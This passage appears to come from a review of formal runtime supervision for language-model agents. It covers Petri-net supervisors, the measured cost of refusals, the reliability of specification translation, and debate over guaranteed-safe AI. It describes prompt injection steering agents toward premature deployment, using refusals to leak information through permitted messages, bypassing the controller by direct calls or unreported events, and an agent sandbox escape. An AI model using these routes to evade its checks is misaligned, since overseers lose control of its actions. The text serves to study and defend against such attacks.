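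Counting can make rules harder to analyse. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a rule language with two counters that a rule can raise, lower and test for zero. No algorithm can decide, for every rule in this language, whether the rule ever forbids anything. The question is decidable for a restricted language whose counters only go up, which is enough for spending caps and quotas. Gu and Zhu avoid the difficulty because, whenever they compute a supervisor, they assume that the net has finitely many reachable markings.

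### Four checks on each proposal

The agent's tool calls, messages and writes to memory are controllable. Tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are uncontrollable. When an uncontrollable event occurs, the software fires the matching transition to keep the marking up to date. If the net does not allow the event at that point, the software stops admitting calls and alerts a human, because the marking may no longer describe the real system.

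The software executes a proposed call only if it passes four checks:

1. An interface can match the proposal to a controllable transition.
2. A validator accepts the call's content, for example because the recipient is on an approved list.
3. The transition is enabled at the current marking.
4. The supervisor permits it.

If a hidden instruction makes the agent propose a deployment before anyone has approved it, the proposal fails the third check, whatever its wording. If the instruction makes the agent propose publishing an approved release during a freeze, the transition is enabled, but the supervisor refuses it. The net and the supervisor control only which actions occur, in what order and how often, so a patch with a backdoor can pass all four checks unless the validator, the tests or a reviewer catches it.

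The deletion algorithm computes the supervisor in advance, using markings instead of automaton states, so the fourth check is a table lookup at run time. The safety proof covers every sequence of proposals and events in the net. It also applies to the running software, under four assumptions about how accurately the net tracks it.

Gu and Zhu tested the third check with a script in place of a language model. The script usually proposed the correct next step but proposed a legitimate step too early 15% of the time. It also requested immediate deployment with a probability that they varied from 0 to 0.5. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting and compared the four checks with a simulated classifier that missed 10% or 30% of injected requests.

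Even with no injected requests, about 15% of episodes under the classifier ended in an unauthorised deployment, because the classifier never blocked premature steps that had not been injected. Under the four checks, no episode ended this way, because *start* needs an approval mark in the net. The checks refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per episode, but the script still finished every task. This completion rate is less informative, since the script always continues after a refusal and a language model might give up.

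### Synthesis for the release agent

The full model of the release agent has 20 places and 18 transitions, and includes the tests, the security scan and the human approval that the simplified version left out. As before, an incident freezes releases, and nothing may go live during a freeze. Gu and Zhu computed the most permissive supervisor for five variants.

| Variant | Reachable markings | Left after deletion | Can software go live? |
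|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rollout that the supervisor can halt | 27 | 22 | no |
| The same, plus an abort for rollouts caught by a freeze | 28 | 25 | no |
| The same, plus freezes that can end | 30 | 28 | yes |
| The same, but a started rollout finishes by itself | 30 | 24 | no |
| Two-step rollout with a separate *publish* command | 32 | 30 | yes |

In the first two variants, a freeze lasts forever. An incident may follow any approval, and the agent can then never use that approval. The supervisor prevents this dead end by refusing the approval. The third variant allows releases, but only because it assumes the supervisor can stop the deployment machinery halfway.

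The fourth variant drops that assumption, so no safe supervisor can permit any rollout, as in the simplified one-step version. The algorithm first deletes the markings in which a rollout is under way, which helps the designer find the cause. Adding a separate *publish* command again solves the problem.

The table treats the human review and the verdict on the tests as controllable, although a supervisor cannot really prevent a human from approving something. If both are uncontrollable, the fourth variant has no safe nonblocking supervisor, and only the six markings where the task is already over remain. The two-step rollout still works even then.

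### When a refused agent tries again

In classical supervisory control, a disabled event does not occur, and there is no penalty for disabling it. When a supervisor refuses a language-model agent's proposed action, the agent receives an error message and makes another proposal, possibly the same one. Gu and Zhu measure a supervisor's *intrusiveness* by the expected number of refusals or model calls before the task ends.

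The most permissive supervisor refuses least at any single marking, but it may let the agent reach a marking where the agent keeps proposing a forbidden action. In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent can reach its goal directly or through a room. At the start, it proposes to enter the room with probability a and to go directly with probability 1 − a. In the room, it proposes a forbidden action with probability b and the exit, which leads to the goal, with probability 1 − b. After a refusal, it chooses again with the same probabilities.

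The most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter, because the room itself is safe, and refuses the forbidden action there. On each visit, it refuses an average of b/(1 − b) proposals before the agent chooses the exit. A stricter supervisor keeps the agent out of the room and refuses only at the start. The expected numbers of refusals are

- most permissive supervisor: ab/(1 − b),
- stricter supervisor: a/(1 − a).

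With a = 0.5, these are 49.5 and 1 when b = 0.99, and 499.5 and 1 when b = 0.999. The ratio grows without limit as b approaches 1, although both supervisors are safe and nonblocking. A hidden instruction that repeatedly calls for the forbidden action could make b this high.

A cap on model calls limits the cost but makes some tasks fail. With b = 0.99 and a cap of 20 calls, the agent runs out of calls in about 41% of runs under the most permissive supervisor. Under the stricter one, this happens about once in a million runs.

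### Refusing by expected cost

Gu and Zhu find the least intrusive supervisor by comparing expected costs. A refusal costs 1. An admitted call costs c, which is 0 if the designer counts only refusals and 1 if the designer counts all model calls. Let J(M) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from marking M under any safe nonblocking supervisor. If a call leads from M to M′, the refined supervisor refuses it when the most permissive supervisor would refuse it, or when

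c + J(M′) > 1 + J(M).

The left side is the cost of admitting the call and continuing from M′, and the right side is the cost of refusing it and staying at M. In the room example with a = 0.5, b = 0.99 and c = 1, finishing takes an average of 100 calls from the room and 2 from the start. Admitting the agent to the room therefore costs 101 and refusing costs 3, so the supervisor refuses. It would admit the agent if b were at most a.

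The values of J depend on one another, so an algorithm has to solve for them together. This takes time polynomial in the number of reachable markings, but that number can be exponential in the size of the net. Gu and Zhu prove that the rule gives a least intrusive supervisor, and the most permissive one when several tie.

For the release agent, the refinement determines whether the security scan must come before the tests. Initially, the agent proposes the scan with probability 0.425, the tests with probability 0.425, and something unusable with probability 0.15. If it has run only the scan, it proposes the tests with probability 0.85. If it has run only the tests, it asks to deploy too early with probability h and otherwise proposes the scan.

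The agent takes 1/0.425 proposals on average to choose the scan, compared with 1/0.85 to choose either check. Requiring the scan first therefore adds about 1.18 refusals. The benefit comes in the half of runs that would have started with the tests, where the agent would then need 1/(1 − h) proposals to choose the scan. If the scan comes first, it needs only 1/0.85 to choose the tests. Requiring the scan first pays off when

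½ × (1/(1 − h) − 1/0.85) > 1/0.425 − 1/0.85,

which simplifies to h > 43/60, or about 0.72.

At h = 0.9, the premature requests cause 4.4 extra refusals under the most permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the refined one. At h = 0.98, the figures are 24.4 and 1.2. If the agent is equally likely to make premature requests after either check, changing the order does not help. A single monitor place can enforce the order. The scan adds a mark to the place, and the tests must take that mark to run.

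The designer has to estimate these probabilities, but a wrong estimate cannot make the supervisor unsafe, because the refinement only adds refusals to a supervisor that is already safe. If the estimate gives every permitted call a positive probability, the refined supervisor is also nonblocking. A wrong estimate can still greatly increase the number of calls the agent needs. Suppose the true values in the room example are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, but the designer estimates 0.5 and 0.99. The supervisor then keeps the agent out of the room, and the agent needs 100 calls on average instead of 2.

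The cost calculation also assumes that the agent's probabilities depend only on the marking and do not change after a refusal, so the software must not tell the agent which calls the supervisor would permit. A real language model receives the error message as input and may then try something else, repeat itself or abandon the task. The threshold of 43/60 therefore applies only to the invented agent, and designers would need to measure a real agent to set their own.

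### How refusals change behaviour

Such measurements must come from runs that include refusals. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a first refusal, one stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation. No number of unblocked runs can distinguish the two, so such runs cannot establish the cost of making the agent safe.

Ray also ran a small language-model agent on the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, with other language models as checkers and 949 episodes in each condition. A strict checker reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient checker blocked 12% of calls and barely affected task completion, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

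In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict checker, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient checker, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a refusal can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

Ray's theory also accounts for such reactions when choosing which calls to block. It minimises the cost of blocking legitimate calls while keeping the expected risk below a limit. In a two-step example with a risk limit of 5%, the cost was 0.55 for a checker that used the whole history and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold. The history helps because Ray's checker has only an imperfect estimate of whether a call is harmful. In Gu and Zhu's model, the supervisor has access to the exact marking, so a record of earlier proposals gives it no advantage. Their safety guarantee is also stricter, since it covers every run rather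 than limiting the average risk.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how checking each call affects whole tasks. It used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agents ran on two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three designs, for 2,970 episodes in total.

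In the first and simplest design, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and then verified the proposed action. The third also gave the verifier the written safety rules. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections in one turn, the system executed the last proposal anyway. An episode counted as a safe success if the final state of the database was correct and an audit found no breach of procedure. The table compares the first design with the third.

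| Model and domain | Completed, without and with verifier | Completed safely, without and with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% and 23.3% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% and 21.5% | 0.0% and 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% and 25.3% | 0.7% and 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% and 5.5% | 2.6% and 2.9% |

For GPT-OSS-20B in the retail domain, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. Yet safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and design. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, mostly by other routes that also broke the rules.

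The low rate of safe success was no higher without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause it. The designs with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Sah and colleagues call this extra computation the verifier tax.

The 94.1% figure applies to one model in one domain and counts proposals rather than episodes. It is also hard to reconcile with the audit, which found violations in most of that model's retail episodes. The verifier and the audit probably applied different standards, since the verifier was instructed to approve some kinds of call that the audit could count as violations.

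Sah and colleagues conclude that agents recover poorly from refusals, but their evidence is mixed. Among episodes with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded when there were no rejections or tool errors, and 18.7% when there were only rejections. These figures include unsafe successes. The success rate fell to 7.7% when an episode had both rejections and tool errors. The finding that GPT-OSS-20B agents never recovered from a safety rejection in retail rests on three cases. Dantas and colleagues also point out that the verifier-tax finding comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

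### Whether looking ahead would help

Synthesis would remove one cause of failed tasks, because a nonblocking supervisor always leaves the agent a permitted way to finish the task. But the agent still has to propose it. In 28 of Sah and colleagues' episodes, the verifier rejected the agent three times in a row for the same reason. An agent that keeps making a forbidden proposal can also get stuck under a nonblocking supervisor.

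A least intrusive supervisor could steer the agent away from places where it tends to get stuck, if the designer knows where those are and another route exists. It could not give the model abilities it lacks. In a separate experiment, giving GPT-OSS-20B more turns in the retail domain raised its success rate only from 3.2% to 5.2%, with no further gain beyond 30 turns.

Many of the violations in the audit concerned the data in a call rather than the order of calls. Sah and colleagues propose a programmed check that every identifier in a call came from an earlier tool result. A Petri net could represent this rule if each result added a mark labelled with the identifiers it returned, and the identifiers in later calls had to match those labels.

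Neither study tested a language model under a synthesised supervisor. The closest evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 safely completed more airline tasks when it worked under Soteria, the plan verifier. But Opus 4.6 was far more capable than the two models in the verifier-tax study, and a language model wrote each plan, so the result does not show how much a synthesised supervisor would contribute.

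Other work from 2026 covers parts of the problem. According to Gu and Zhu, CapLease makes authorisations consumable and SafeHarness limits how often an agent can use a capability, but neither computes a supervisor from a net. They say that ContrAgent's rules are not computed from a net either, or synthesised to remain safe under uncontrollable outcomes. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) address an earlier step. They analyse an agent's workflow for hazards and turn the resulting safety requirements into enforceable rules about data flows and sequences of tool calls. Such an analysis could help a designer decide which markings to forbid.

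Someone still has to write the net, and language models are not yet reliable at similar work, according to a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite. When the models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning.

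## Whether a proof about the model holds for the running system

The proof for a synthesised supervisor is about the net, automaton or game from which an algorithm computed it. The software an agent runs on has files, passwords, network connections and users that this model leaves out. Gu and Zhu prove that safety on the net carries over to the running system under four assumptions.

### A theorem with four assumptions

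A concrete state of the running system includes all its data, files, credentials and messages at one moment. It is safe if the system has executed no unauthorised action. Gu and Zhu link each concrete state to a marking that describes it. Many concrete states can share a marking. For example, states that differ only in the text of a patch may all correspond to the marking in which the tests have passed and one approval is unspent. The assumptions are:

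1. Matching start: the system's first state corresponds to the net's initial marking.
2. Faithful steps: if a state and a marking correspond, they still correspond after any admitted action or recorded event. Internal steps, such as drafting text or receiving a refusal, leave the marking as it was, and it still fits.
3. Recognised danger: an unsafe state corresponds only to forbidden markings.
4. No bypass: every consequential action by the agent goes through the supervisor's checks, and the software records every outside event as an uncontrollable transition that the net allows at that point.

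The theorem is that if these assumptions hold and the supervisor is safe on the net, the running system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At the start, the state and the marking correspond by the first assumption. Suppose they still correspond after some number of steps, and that the supervised net can reach this marking. By the fourth assumption, the next step is an admitted action, a recorded event or an internal step. The supervisor permitted the action, and it can never forbid an event, so in both cases the supervised net can also reach the new marking. By the second assumption, this marking corresponds to the new state. An internal step leaves the marking unchanged. The correspondence therefore holds throughout the run. Since the supervisor is safe, the marking is never forbidden, so by the third assumption the state is never unsafe.

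Gu and Zhu show that the theorem needs every assumption by giving a failure for each, and two for the last.

| Assumption that fails | Example | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching start | The net begins with an approval that no human gave | Care in writing the net |
| Faithful steps | The software treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes a test copy | A correct interface between calls and transitions |
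| Recognised danger | The list of forbidden markings omits those in which a credential has leaked | Care in writing the net |
| No bypass, for actions | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line | A sandbox, and a broker that alone holds the credentials |
| No bypass, for events | An incident freezes releases, but the supervisor's software never records it | Authenticated reports from the source of the event |

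They consider the interface, which turns the agent's text into a transition, the part most likely to go wrong in practice.

The second assumption also constrains timing. The software must process proposals and events one at a time, because otherwise two agents could pass the check with the same unused approval. It must record an event only after the event has happened. An admitted action and the change of marking must take effect together, with no outside event in between. This is hard to meet when the action is a command to a distant server, since a freeze may begin while the command is on its way.

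Earlier methods rest on similar conditions. The water-tank shield needed an abstraction that permitted everything the real tank could do, and the braking monitor needed the true deceleration. In each case, the model may allow more than reality does without endangering safety, because the argument only requires every real step to have a counterpart in the model. Some steps in the model may be impossible in reality, so the theorem covers safety but not nonblocking. For example, if the net can only reach completion through a human approval, and the only person who can give it has left the company, the real task is stuck even though the net is nonblocking.

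### Errors in the specification

The third assumption depends on somebody having written down the right rule. Take "a refund only after an identity check", and suppose that a language model translates it as

G (c → F r),

which means that a refund eventually follows every confirmed check. The formula is grammatical, and some runs satisfy it, so routine checks accept it. But it allows refunds without any check, and demands one for every customer who proves their identity.

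*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of such errors. It uses PDDL, in which a planning task consists of two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. In Planetarium, a language model writes the problem file from an English description and the finished domain file.

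Different files can express the same task. With two blocks, the goal "block 1 is on block 2" implies that block 2 is on the table and that nothing is on block 1, so a file may include these facts or leave them out. Planetarium's algorithm turns each file into a graph of objects and facts and adds the facts that the goal implies. It then checks whether renaming the objects can make the model's graph identical to that of the reference answer.

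With no worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote files that a program could parse in 96.1% of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. So in about 70% of cases, a planner could have produced a valid plan for the wrong task. Gemma 2 27B, the best model with extra training on such translations, got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases.

Many of the errors behind these figures came from declaring types of object in domains that do not use types, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this. The models had often followed the wrong convention rather than misunderstood the request. The benchmark also contains errors. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that half of its 6,172 problems about painting floor tiles have descriptions that contradict the reference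 answers. In their sample of 300 problems from all three domains, 58 had this defect, so even a perfect translator could have scored only 80.7%. The defect is too rare to explain a score of 24.8%.

Planetarium's tasks are also very different from safety rules, since they involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles. Temporal logic is closer to the rules in a supervisor's specification. Dantas and colleagues cite a 2023 tool for temporal logic that got the meaning right in 44.4% to 86.11% of cases, depending on how it resolved ambiguities.

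### Translation in 2026

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) let a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, revise its translation up to twice. Their program accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, had a valid plan and satisfied a critic, which was the same language model with different instructions. Afterwards they compared the files with reference answers that the program had not used. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for runs without a worked example in the prompt and the second is for runs with one. Each run covered at most 60 problems.

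| Problems | Accepted by the program | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 50.0% and 58.3% | 26.7% and 41.7% |
| AutoPlanBench, in the same three domains | 77.2% and 75.0% | 84.2% and 71.4% |
| Problems with durations or quantities | 50.0% and 73.3% | 0.0% and 6.7% |

AutoPlanBench used templates to generate its descriptions from the reference files, which probably made the descriptions easier to translate back. The comparison in the last row is very strict, so a file that fails it may still describe the task correctly. Runs with the stronger GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern, with acceptance often high and matches more variable.

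The critic's verdicts were unreliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of them by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files the critic accepted were unfaithful to the description, and eight of the 12 it rejected were faithful.

Vaccarino and colleagues replaced language-model critics with fixed checks. One compares the number of objects in the description with the number in the file, and another looks for goals that no sequence of actions could reach. A language model revises the file only if a check finds a fault, and the program keeps the revision only if the checks then find fewer faults. Across five benchmarks and four models, this method raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points compared with a single attempt. It spoiled 1.3% of the files that were initially correct, whereas repair guided by a language-model critic spoiled 11.8%. The average accuracy gain includes logic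 and optimisation problems, for which the benchmarks score only the final answer, and a wrong formula sometimes gives the right answer.

Newer models do much better when judged by whether the resulting plan works. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that agents using GPT-5.4 to write PDDL solved every problem in three of four sets from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, and over 90% in the fourth. A wrong goal produces a plan that visibly fails, but safety rules get no such test, so a prohibition missing from a specification may go unnoticed until an agent does the forbidden thing.

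### Permitted actions with harmful content

Gu and Zhu need a net with finitely many markings to compute a supervisor, so the net represents each email only by its class, such as "message to a customer", and omits the text. Two emails of the same class lead to the same marking, so the supervisor has to treat them alike, even if one contains a password. If the designer forbids that marking, the agent can't send any emails of that class. If the designer allows it, the third assumption fails for any notion of safety that counts the leak as unsafe, because the same marking then describes both a safe state and an unsafe one.

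The guarantee therefore covers a credential leak only if the leak requires an action that the net or supervisor would block at that point. Catching anything else depends on the validator, which Gu and Zhu do not analyse, and on tests and human reviews. If a reviewer misses a hidden backdoor, the approval is still genuine, and a matching hash shows only that the agent is releasing the version the reviewer saw.

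Refusals can leak information too. A hidden instruction might make the agent propose a protected action, observe whether the supervisor refuses it, and pass the result on in a permitted message. This is a second reason to hide from the agent which calls the supervisor would permit.

An agent can also get identifiers wrong or invent them. Dantas and colleagues compared the safety domains that seven verification and enforcement systems cover. Six did not address whether credentials were genuine, and the seventh addressed this only in part.

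### Bypassing the controller

A supervisor has no effect on an action that never reaches it. Gu and Zhu therefore rely on a sandbox and a broker to keep the agent from using the tools without going through the checks. The sandbox limits what the agent's program can reach, and the broker holds the passwords the tools need. Such barriers can fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached outside systems, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

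Events can also bypass the supervisor, and no sandbox prevents that. The result of an admitted call comes back through the software that made the call, and a human decision can pass through that software too if the designer gives it no other way to take effect. But an incident, or the end of a rollout already under way, happens elsewhere, so its source has to report it.

The alert for events that the net does not allow cannot catch an event that nobody reports. It also misses an incident reported late, because the net allows an incident at that point. Gu and Zhu suggest asking the source whether a freeze is in force before admitting a release. As with the status check for hidden incidents, this works only if no freeze can begin between the answer and the release.

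### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) seek the same kind of guarantee for advanced AI in general. Their approach requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Others can then check the proof. The world model plays the role of the plant in supervisory control, but it may have to cover people, economies and living cells, whereas a release agent's world is mostly software that people designed.

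Critics doubt that anybody can build such a model. Andrew Dickson argued this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world accurately. Nobody has equations for how a reader will respond to a message, or for everything that a new molecule will do in a human body. Even with the right equations, one would also need accurate measurements of present conditions. The objection implies that the first three assumptions of Gu and Zhu's theorem cannot hold outside narrow technical settings.

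One reply is that a model does not have to predict what will happen, as long as it includes everything that might. The water-tank shield worked without forecasting when people would draw water, because it allowed for every possible outflow. This reply is good where there are reliable and fairly tight limits on what can happen, but weak for human behaviour. A model in which people may respond to a message in any way includes a harmful response to almost every message, so a supervisor based on it would have to keep the agent silent.

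Another reply is that the guarantee can be a bound on probability, which Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal allows. The probabilities then need their own evidence. Data from ordinary use may provide little evidence about an attacker, or about an AI system whose actions change the conditions under which the data were collected.

Supporters also point out that AI systems could help write the models and find the proofs. This is a strong point for proofs, because a small, trusted program can check a proof even if its author is untrustworthy. No comparable program can check that a model matches the world or that a specification matches what people meant, and the experiments with PDDL show that a formally valid file can easily describe the wrong task.

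The proposal is most convincing for bounded jobs, such as controlling a machine whose physics is well understood. Restricting AI to such jobs would give up much of what people want from it, and would not protect against less restricted systems that others build.

### How the 2026 review grades the evidence

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims in the 38 studies they reviewed, using GRADE, a scale from medicine with the levels High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. A rating is a judgement of how close a reported figure probably is to the one that more and larger studies would find. Each claim started at High and dropped one level for each of these faults in its evidence: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, settings that were too narrow or artificial, and too little data.

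No claim kept its High rating, and two ended at Moderate. The first is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. The second is that language models write grammatical temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the formulas have the intended meaning. The remaining seven claims ended at Very Low, including the range of 24.8% to 34.2% for PDDL, the verifier tax, and the finding that runtime rules achieved full compliance in closed settings. Very Low means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one, not that the effect is absent.

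The scale may be generous, because medical guidelines start observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues say that readers who prefer this stricter rule should lower every rating by one level. They judged the risk of bias to be low in six studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12, and did not rate the other six, which made no claim that could be rated this way. Fifteen of the 38 studies had not passed peer review.

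The review also reports its own weaknesses. One person chose the studies. When three of its authors later screened 37 records from a repeated search, they agreed well with one another, but all three rejected three studies that the review had included and accepted 11 that it had missed.

GRADE applies to measurements, so a low rating does not weaken a theorem such as Gu and Zhu's. But the theorem depends on four assumptions, and none of the nine claims includes a measurement of how often deployed software meets them.
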